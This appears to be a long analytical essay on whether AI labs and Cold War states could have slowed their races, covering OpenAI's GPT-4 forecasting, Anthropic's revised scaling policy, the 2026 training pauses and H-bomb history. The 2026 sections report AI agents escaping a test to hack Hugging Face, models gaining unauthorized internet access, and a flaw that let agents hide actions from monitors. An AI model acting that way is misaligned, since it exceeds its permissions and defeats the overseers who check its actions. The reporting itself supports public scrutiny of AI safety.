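OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the same day that Anthropic released Claude. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the model's risks, the company examined whether its own launch would intensify a race. It defined "acceleration risk" as the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and shorten the time until more advanced AI arrived. It wrote that this was one reason why it had spent six months on safety research and testing before the launch. (Another version of the card gives eight months.)

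OpenAI then recruited forecasters for their record of accurate predictions and asked them how changes to the launch's timing, publicity and commercial terms would affect measurable signs of acceleration. They predicted that delaying the launch another six months would reduce acceleration, as would quieter publicity than an earlier model, GPT-3, had received. OpenAI also evaluated the effects abroad and expected the main one to be greater demand for competitors' products in other countries.

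The forecast is the best evidence that a company in the race saw its release date as a choice with consequences for everyone else. OpenAI asked the question when no law required it to, and published an unflattering answer. It then launched without the further delay, and didn't say how much acceleration the delay would have prevented or why it had decided against it. Launching in March was reasonable if the forecasters thought a delay would reduce acceleration by 2 percent, but if they thought 40 percent, OpenAI owed the public an explanation. OpenAI called the method experimental, and forecasters with excellent records on elections may know little about how a rival laboratory plans its launches.

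GPT-4's March release date also mattered less than it seemed to, because a version of the model had already been in public use for five weeks. Microsoft confirmed on launch day that the new Bing had been running on GPT-4. OpenAI also said it had learned from recent releases, presumably ChatGPT, that a quiet launch has limited effect when the public can easily use a striking new capability.

A footnote in the card quotes a promise from OpenAI's 2018 Charter. The company was concerned that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which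 OpenAI published in February 2023, cited this clause as one way the company's structure gave it the right incentives.

The promise had no effect on what happened in 2022 and 2023. Anthropic was the obvious candidate for a safety-conscious project, but hardly anyone thought it had an even chance of building AGI within two years. OpenAI would also have decided whether a rival qualified. In the next part of the Charter, on its website, OpenAI states that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because safety advocacy alone would not be enough. So OpenAI had promised to stay among the leaders, but to stop racing if a qualifying rival came close to AGI. Someone who thinks races are hard to leave would expect the effort to stay among the leaders to keep OpenAI from stopping.

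In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that omit the promise, which Euronews (2026) took to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, with the promise included.

### A paper about signals

In October 2023 CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, in which Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner asked how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say about AI. Their answer was costly signals, which are statements or actions that the sender will pay for if it backs down. They distinguished four kinds:

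- Tying hands means making a public commitment that it would be embarrassing to break.
- Sunk costs are costs that a sender accepts from the start, for example by building expensive test facilities.
- Installment costs fall due later, as when a government or company agrees to continuing checks on its systems.
- Reducible costs are paid at the outset but can be recovered over time, for example by investing in models that are easier to interpret.

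Imbrie, Daniels and Toner treated Anthropic's delay of Claude as an installment cost, because the company gave up future revenue it could not recover. They thought the delay made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible and avoided "the kind of frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur". They considered OpenAI's GPT-4 system card a much weaker signal. Researchers who wanted to understand the model's risks had received the card well, but ChatGPT's release four months earlier had created a sense of urgency in large technology companies, and Google had shortened its reviews. The three thought this looked much like the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid.

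The praise for Anthropic needs a qualification, because few people outside the industry knew in 2022 that Claude existed, so few could see that the company was holding it back. According to Hao, the rivals who heard about Claude took it as a reason to hurry. Anthropic's restraint might have worked better as a signal if the company had announced that it had such a model and didn't intend to release it before a certain date, but that announcement would also have advertised what the technology could do.

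Toner's co-authorship was awkward because she sat on the board of the company the paper criticized. Futurism relays a New York Times report that Altman reprimanded her in an email, writing that the paper endangered OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* reports, citing The New Yorker, that he then set board members against each other to force her out. Toner apologized to the board for not foreseeing how people would read the paper. Fortune (2024) reported her later claim that Altman had lied to other directors to remove her. OpenAI didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

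The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, and he returned within five days. Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the dismissal was about trust and not AI safety, according to a December article in Fortune (2023). She has also said that the press made far too much of the paper. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded that the board hadn't acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Both accounts weigh against reading the dismissal as a fight between caution and speed.

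The quarrel still bears on whether the race was a choice, because OpenAI's board had the legal power to delay a release. Few companies' directors would think of using that power for the public's sake. To use it, OpenAI's directors needed to know what the company was about to release and how it had tested it, but they weren't told about ChatGPT before its release. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved only one. These accounts come largely from people who opposed Altman. If they are accurate, Altman's own conduct, not competition from Google, disabled a safeguard that OpenAI had built for itself.

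But the board's defeat supports those who stress constraint. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft. Directors who can't keep the staff after dismissing the chief executive have much less power than their legal documents suggest.

### Trigger or cause

A trigger decides when something happens that was going to happen anyway, while a cause in the fuller sense decides whether it happens at all. In the avalanche that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe, a skier's last turn is a trigger and the steepness of the slope is a cause. ChatGPT clearly changed some of the events of that winter more than others:

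| Event | Days after ChatGPT's release | Would it have happened without ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|
| First report of Google's "code red" | 21 | No, because ChatGPT was the reason for it |
| Google announces Bard | 68 | Probably, but later |
| Microsoft presents the new Bing | 69 | Probably, since Microsoft already had access to OpenAI's models |
| OpenAI releases GPT-4 | 104 | Yes, since preparations began in August 2022 |
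| Anthropic releases Claude | 104 | Probably later, since Anthropic was waiting for public systems to catch up |
| Google forms Google DeepMind | 141 | Unclear |

The critics can point to the first two rows. Google had owned suitable chatbots for almost three years, but changed its plans within weeks of a release that a particular group of people chose to make. People who think the race was coming anyway can point to the number of companies with similar systems. If De Freitas and Shazeer could leave Google because it wouldn't release their chatbot and then release one themselves, no single company's refusal could have kept the technology private for long.

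Whether OpenAI's restraint would have mattered depends on how likely other companies were to release a chatbot first. Suppose OpenAI and three other companies each had a usable chatbot and an independent 5 percent chance of releasing it in any given month. The chance that at least one would release within a year is about 91 percent. Without OpenAI it is still 84 percent, so OpenAI's restraint would have achieved little. But if the other three were waiting for somebody else to go first, and each had only a 1 percent chance per month of releasing before then, the chance without OpenAI falls to about 30 percent.

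Google's record fits the lower figure better. If Google had a 5 percent chance of releasing a chatbot each month, the chance of it releasing none in the 34 months between Meena and ChatGPT would be only about 17 percent. If the monthly chance was 1 percent, the chance of it releasing none would be 71 percent. Google's long wait is therefore about four times as likely if it was reluctant to go first. But the first chatbots were worse than later ones, and the ratio falls to about two if we count only from LaMDA.

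A release also had to alarm a competitor to start a race. BlenderBot and Character.AI were both open to the public before ChatGPT, but Google declared no emergency over either. ChatGPT stood out because it was free, anyone could use it, and it answered the kinds of questions that people had been typing into Google. The model itself wasn't the difference, since developers already had GPT-3.5. These features were OpenAI's choices, although its staff didn't foresee the consequences. But the choices were also fairly obvious, and some other company would probably have made them sooner or later.

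The most useful evidence would be Google's internal plans from before 30 November 2022. If they included a public chatbot for 2023, ChatGPT mainly changed when Google released one. If they didn't, or if a senior executive had ruled one out, OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT had a much larger effect. The slides that the New York Times saw don't settle this, because they date from after the code red.

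It would also help to know whether rivals were reacting to lost customers or to news. Baidu, China's largest search company, announced a chatbot in February 2023 and presented it in March, although OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in China. Baidu wasn't losing users to a product they couldn't officially get, so seeing what ChatGPT could do must have been enough to prompt the company, either because it saw what customers wanted or because it and its investors didn't want to look slow. This roughly matches the effect OpenAI expected GPT-4 to have abroad. It also means that talk about who was ahead could have affected companies even if they hadn't lost sales.

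A company can change a launch date in weeks, but Alphabet's capital spending hardly grew in the year after the code red. It was $31.5 billion in 2022, $32.3 billion in 2023 and $52.5 billion in 2024. Some of the money moved from offices to servers, and data centres take time to plan, so the rise in 2024 may be a delayed effect of ChatGPT. It may also reflect how much AI had improved by then, in which case Alphabet might have spent the money whichever company had released a chatbot first.

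*Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Altman had sounded the alarm at OpenAI in December 2025 because of Google's progress, three years after Pichai had done the same at Google because of OpenAI's. Two chief executives of quite different temperament reacted in the same way once a rival threatened their main product, as one would expect if the market was driving them. But this is evidence about a race that had already started. In 2022 Google and Anthropic both held back chatbots while nobody was pressing them, and both sped up once OpenAI released its own.

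Even if OpenAI's decision changed only the timing of the competition, that could still matter. A year's delay would have given safety researchers and lawmakers longer to prepare if they had known what was coming, but many of them learned it from ChatGPT. In March 2023 researchers and executives published an open letter asking for a pause, and in June the European Parliament added rules for models like the one behind ChatGPT to its draft AI law. If the haste at Google was a result of OpenAI's decision, these responses were too.

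## How much room firms have had to slow down

Google and Anthropic held back their chatbots in 2022, when no rival was pressing them. By 2026 the leading companies were selling similar products to the same customers, so their conduct that year is a harder test of the claim that they have no choice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all slowed down that year even though it was expensive, which they would not have done if the claim were literally true. But most of these slowdowns lasted days or weeks, and in the same year Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop if its safeguards fell short.

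### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4. Up to June 2026, the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

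These figures somewhat exaggerate the rivalry, because a company can overtake its own earlier model. On Epoch's scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro (157.9, March 2026) passed its GPT-5.3 Codex (155.9, February), and GPT-5.5 Pro (161.3, April) then passed both. Some leads are also too small to mean much. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex, scored 0.3 points lower, but Epoch's range of uncertainty for it runs from 152.3 to 163.1.

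A company in first place should still expect to lose it by stopping for two months, but a company can evidently survive that loss. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). By Epoch's scores, other companies' models led the index for nearly all of that time.

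Customers seem to want recent models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, an article on the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, reports that more than 80 percent of the company's latest quarterly revenue came from models less than six months old. Anthropic would have lost a smaller share of its revenue by releasing nothing for six months, because many of those customers would have kept using its older models, but others would have left. The company warns investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

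### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic publicly committed in September 2023 "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025). This commitment to stop if necessary didn't depend on what other companies did.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, makes the promise conditional. Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that the danger to society depends on every developer, so if one paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" and says it is changing the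 policy because it thinks the situation probably will arise.

So Anthropic gave up the pledge before facing the choice the pledge was meant for. It argued that a pause would do no good, which is a version of the replaceability argument, rather than making the usual claim of necessity, that a pause would ruin the company. Elsewhere it gave more commercial reasons. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" as well as a lack of effective regulation. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

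Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. For now, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

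The second promise amounts to "I will be careful if you are", which is what a player in an assurance game ought to offer. But a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from it, and in practice so does any serious doubt about a competitor. The first promise requires a long lead, which companies rarely have if the top model changes every seven weeks. The most likely situation is a close contest in which at least one company's precautions are poor or unknown, and the policy contains no promise to delay in that situation. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell which situation it is in. Its later proposal for outside evaluators inside every frontier firm would provide some of that information.

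The new policy is stricter than the old one about disclosure. If Anthropic judges that systems like its own pose a high risk and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to its rivals, it must publish how it compared itself with them, how the comparison affected the decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. The board and an independent trust must also approve. A company that follows these rules can't simply say that competition left it no choice.

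Many people felt misled all the same. A post on LessWrong, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concedes that the old policy gave the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast" (as Odysseus did so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens), and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company this way. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such pledges by AI companies worthless.

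This episode is good evidence that competition weakens promises, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was unable to pause, because the company never tried. Even without rivals, the old promise had a drawback, since it might have obliged the company to stop over a danger that later turned out to be small.

### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic had prepared for a situation in which a careful company would have to pause alone. Less than six months later, OpenAI publicly paused, and Anthropic said it didn't need to.

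In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or reach the internet, then decided job by job which could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned run for longer.

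OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model on 7 August, after early tests suggested it might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier firm had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the model's abilities but judged its new safeguards good enough for release. AFP reported that the rollout began two days later.

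Anthropic's models had also got into outside systems during tests, after someone accidentally gave them internet access. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company said on 14 August that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. But in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The two companies' actions were more alike than their descriptions of them.

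OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests.

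| What the company did | Made public | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI delayed Astra | 7 August | Early tests of its hacking ability | Several weeks |
| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning | 18 August | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks |
| OpenAI held back its largest planned run | 18 August | The attack and the evidence about Astra | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic halted some evaluations and training | 31 August | Its models' access to outside systems | Several weeks |
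| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | September | A model's access to the internet | 11 days |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Internal safety tests | No new date |

In September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry as a whole had no need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

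His position makes sense if self-interest is enough to make a company wait for a safe product, because there would then be no collective-action problem to solve. But some of the harm from an accident falls on competitors. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic's prospectus warns that an incident involving any company's model could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation. Suppose an accident at one of four equal companies would cost the industry $8 billion, spread evenly. The company at fault would lose $2 billion, so it would have no commercial reason to spend more than that on preventing the accident, even though the other three would lose $6 billion between them and victims would suffer further losses. Self-interest may therefore produce some caution, as it did at Meta, but too little.

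### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. The cost was probably modest for the company, since work on customers' products continued. Customers in August were paying for models OpenAI had already trained, so any loss from the pause would come later, if the next model was late.

The new monitoring system, which watches for dangerous behaviour when models use tools, is a more lasting burden. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it watches. If all of a project's computing needed this monitoring and the company had no spare capacity, ten months of work would take twelve. That delay would be longer than either training pause, though most projects include plenty of computing that doesn't need monitoring.

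There is little sign that OpenAI's rivals gained from its slowing down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI and others. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent that quarter, down from 145 percent in the quarter before. Mowshowitz attributes this to customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's models and to the quality of Astra, the model OpenAI had delayed. One quarter is weak evidence, especially since Anthropic had also paused some work. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 during OpenAI's September pause, but it must have prepared that launch well beforehand.

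OpenAI also revealed the two-week pause only after it had ended. A rival that learns of a pause afterwards can't rush out a product to exploit it, but it also can't respond with a pause of its own. This secrecy therefore protects a company that slows down but does little to build trust.

### Losing money and being unable to stop

"We can't slow down" may mean that a company would earn less if it slowed, or that it would permanently lose its place at the frontier and perhaps fail. The pauses refute the claim only if "can't" means that companies are unable to stop at all. Whether a longer pause would ruin a company depends on how much money it has and what it owes, and Anthropic's prospectus shows both unusually clearly.

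Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent, so its costs on that basis were about $15 billion. If a pause drove away a quarter of its sales and its costs didn't fall, it would lose about $2.4 billion a quarter. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand, enough to cover such losses for more than a decade. (The company also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, but he attributes this to an accounting change in the value of its notes as its shares rose.)

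This calculation understates the cost of a pause, because adjusted margins leave out some costs and Anthropic's bills are about to grow. Since late 2025 it has agreed to pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers, and it owes the money whatever happens to its business. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* cites a Wall Street Journal figure of $475 billion over the next decade, and Mowshowitz, who seems to include contracts that aren't yet firm, puts the total at roughly $800 billion. The $417 billion is about six years' revenue at the third quarter's rate of sales, and Anthropic's cash on hand would cover less than a third of it. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the company's warning that slower growth than expected could strain its finances and raise the risk of default.

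The evidence therefore supports the claim that a company "will lose money by slowing" for a pause of weeks or a few months. A pause of a year or two might threaten Anthropic, but mainly because it chose to sign contracts that make growth closer to a need than an ordinary commercial wish. Anthropic could reply, correctly, that without those contracts it would have too little computing power to compete, but competing at the frontier was also its decision.

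Shareholder pressure is a weaker excuse for not slowing down. The Los Angeles Times complains that public investors will have no voice in running Anthropic because the founders keep control through a special class of shares. Outside shareholders therefore couldn't dismiss the founders for slowing down, though they could sell their shares and make it harder to raise money. Even so, by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will not limit the pace of its development unilaterally, beyond admitting outside evaluators. It also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work of building better AI. David Hsu, a management professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company is asking investors "to fund a race" while conceding that capability could outpace safety (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages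 of risks*).

All of this concerns some of the richest companies in the industry. A start-up with one product and six months' cash might not survive even a short pause, so its claim to have no choice would be more credible.

### Why it took a shock

Critics can read the pauses as proof that the companies had a choice all along. No law required them to stop, they chose their own dates for starting again, and they stayed in business. Defenders can answer that most of the pauses began after a company lost control of its own models, which suggests that competition keeps companies from slowing down until something frightening happens.

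OpenAI delayed Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, which partly contradicts the defenders. But it did so within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, when staff, officials and customers were all paying attention. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had already left. Competition for talent may therefore give a company a reason to slow down, at least after an accident.

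The shock may also have made companies less worried about slowing down alone. Every major lab reported cyber incidents that summer, so any company that paused could reasonably guess that its rivals would be cautious too. If so, we can learn little from these cases about whether a company would pause while its competitors sped ahead.

OpenAI's own account of the attack supports the critics more than the pauses do. The company believes the existing safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, but it wasn't applying them to the research job involved. It also wasn't monitoring every training run that used tools. It began to do so after the attack, using roughly a fifth more computing power, which it presumably could have spared in June as well. The difference between June and August was OpenAI's estimate of the danger. A defender can fairly reply that nobody uses that much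 computing power to guard against a risk that looks remote, but that is a judgment about risk. Competition may have influenced the judgment by making every precaution look more burdensome, but it didn't make the precaution impossible.

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws in its software, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). But on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, two organisations that test AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards,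 but they hadn't verified this. The eleven-day pause may have given OpenAI enough time to fix the flaws it knew about, but outsiders couldn't yet confirm that the system was safe.

Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, called the August pause a good sign. She argued that what matters is whether companies give themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard, by choice or because they must. Freedman expects that time to be limited by market pressure and by the difficulty of checking a model's behaviour from inside the company. Market pressure probably grows with the length of the delay. Yeni Şafak, citing Epoch AI, reports that freely downloadable models trail paid ones by only about four months. A company that pauses for two weeks keeps most of that lead, but after a four-month pause its customers could get a model about as good for much less money. No frontier firm has yet tried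 a pause that long.

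## What earlier arms races show about choice and constraint

Because no frontier firm has paused for long, both sides of the dispute look for evidence in the arms races of the twentieth century. Many of the archives are now open, so historians can compare what officials believed about a rival with what the rival was doing.

### The Manhattan Project after Germany dropped out

German chemists split the uranium atom in 1938, and physicists who had fled Hitler feared that he would get an atomic bomb first. The Stanford historian David Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that this fear drove the British and American projects, although Germany decided in 1942 not to make a serious effort to build a bomb. He cites an estimate that about 1,000 people worked on the German project, whereas the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000.

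The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project in 1944. In a 1985 essay quoted by Miller (2005), he explained that he had convinced himself the Allies needed a bomb only to deter Germany from using one. *Joseph Rotblat*, a biography, records that he doubted from the start whether his presence was justified, but stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up on a bomb long before, and he resigned. Officials accused him of spying and forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, according to Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009). John Holdren's obituary of him, *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

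Rotblat's essay gives several reasons why others stayed, none of which had to do with beating Germany to the bomb. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and a few feared for their careers. Rotblat also recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Russians.

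Continuing the Manhattan Project wasn't necessarily wrong. The United States was still fighting Japan, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that they might use the bomb there. But the war with Japan was a new reason for the project, and it needed its own argument. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his blog Restricted Data, finds no sign that anyone with the authority to drop the bomb agonized over it beforehand. So the American commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024 chose as its precedent a project that continued after the race that had justified it was over.

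The bomb then helped to start a real race. In early 1945 the Soviet project was about as small as the German one. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made it a crash programme, and by 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, many of them mining uranium. Holloway gives these figures in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). He once shared the physicist Niels Bohr's hope that telling Stalin about the bomb in advance would have led to cooperation. He now thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb anyway, though telling him openly might have left less bitterness.

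### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched the first satellite. American officials began to fear that the Soviet Union would soon have far more missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, was speaking of a "missile gap" by August 1958. The following year the columnist Joseph Alsop wrote that the Soviet Union might have 1,500 ICBMs by 1963, against 130 American ones.

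The secret estimates were lower, but they disagreed widely. A 1961 memo, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), lists the previous year's forecasts of Soviet ICBMs on launchers:

| Who made the estimate | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |

The actual number was four, including prototypes, according to the encyclopedia article *Missile gap*. The most cautious forecast for 1961 was about twelve times that, and the Air Force's was fifty times that.

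Each service had an interest in its own answer, since the Air Force would get most of any new missiles and the Army and Navy would compete with it for money. But nobody had good evidence. A later history by the CIA (1975) describes "an information gap of major proportions" that closed only in late 1961, after satellites had photographed the Soviet Union. British analysts made better estimates from much the same raw intelligence, so American assumptions were also at fault. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) records that even in September 1961 the Air Force's intelligence chief thought about 50 launchers were likely, partly because the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged such inferences by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

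Kennedy's part is harder to judge. Military Wiki says the CIA's director briefed him on the conflicting estimates in July 1960, and he kept using the missile gap in his presidential campaign. But the official forecasts still predicted a gap, so he may well have believed in it. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said there was no evidence of a large Soviet build-up. In March, Kennedy still asked Congress to speed up the submarine missile programme and double the production capacity for Minuteman ICBMs. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen.

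McNamara said in 1967 that the United States wouldn't have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. By then the Soviet Union was building ICBMs quickly, and around 1970 it had more of them than the United States. The American build-up was probably one reason, as the security dilemma would predict, although the Soviet retreat in the Cuban missile crisis was another. Of the four cases, this one best supports the critics of race rhetoric, because the fear was false, was politically useful, and persisted despite the evidence against it.

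### "In that case, we have no choice"

On 31 January 1950, four months after announcing that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb, President Truman met three advisers for seven minutes to decide whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. He asked whether the Russians could do it, and the advisers nodded. "In that case," he said, "we have no choice. We'll go ahead." McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, tells the story in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books.

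Truman did have other options. The previous October, the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, led by Robert Oppenheimer, had all hoped to avoid developing the weapon. Most of them wanted an unqualified American commitment not to build it. Two members, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other nations to make the same pledge. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors because other countries could probably detect a test from afar, as the United States had just detected the Soviet atomic test.

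Bundy thinks this idea was close to a ban on thermonuclear tests. A country couldn't be sure it had a thermonuclear bomb without testing one, so a test ban would have achieved much of what a ban on the weapon would. But as far as Bundy could discover, nobody asked Fermi and Rabi to elaborate or put the idea to Truman. The scientists kept their advice secret, as they had promised, while the bomb's supporters lobbied hard. Oppenheimer also made the argument cruder. On 21 October he had called exploring the weapon unavoidable, but within ten days he opposed any development.

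The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb if the United States did not, and that American restraint wouldn't stop others from building it. Both statements are compatible with an assurance game, because neither implies that having the bomb is better than nobody having it. On those premises, Truman needed a reliable way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was holding back, and Fermi and Rabi had suggested one.

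Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly on the issue as his advisers presented it, and that a president who abstained alone would have suffered badly at home if the Soviet Union had then succeeded. But he faults the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, for treating public and congressional opinion as fixed rather than as something a president can change. Truman had made opinion harder to change by insisting on secrecy and deciding before the public could debate the matter.

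The physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, asked in the 1970s how the United States would have fared if it had held off on developing the hydrogen bomb. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint, and that the United States would have begun a crash programme after the Soviet test of August 1953. The device tested then got part of its energy from fusion but was not a true hydrogen bomb.

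| | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| First American hydrogen bomb test | November 1952 | Late 1955 or early 1956 | Late 1955 or early 1956 |
| First Soviet hydrogen bomb test | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

York thought the Soviet bomb would have come later without the American test of 1952, which showed that such a bomb was possible. Even in his worst case the two countries would have drawn level, and Wellerstein adds that in 1955 the United States had 3,057 nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union's 200. He also notes a weakness in the argument, that nobody knows how much the crash programme sped up the decisive American idea of 1951.

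The evidence mostly suggests that American restraint would not have slowed the Soviet programme, which supports those who stress constraint. Soviet physicists were studying the feasibility of a hydrogen bomb by June 1948, a year and a half before Truman decided to pursue one, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. Holloway doubted that Stalin would have reciprocated American restraint, given his "malevolent and suspicious personality", as Amok Dispatch quotes him in a short summary of his book *Stalin and the Bomb*. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet weapon, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness and carried on.

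A test ban would have met some of the same suspicion. According to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, Stalin saw American proposals for international control as a way to make the American monopoly permanent. At the end of 1949 the Soviet Union had enough plutonium for only its second and third atomic bombs, so a freeze on the next weapon would have appealed much more to Washington than to Moscow.

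But American actions did influence Soviet physicists. Holloway reported in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) that information from American laboratories first aroused their interest in the weapon, and that Truman's decision and the American tests made their work more urgent. A 1990 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* argued that fallout from the first American test may have given away the design, but Holloway reports Russian evidence that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from the fallout.

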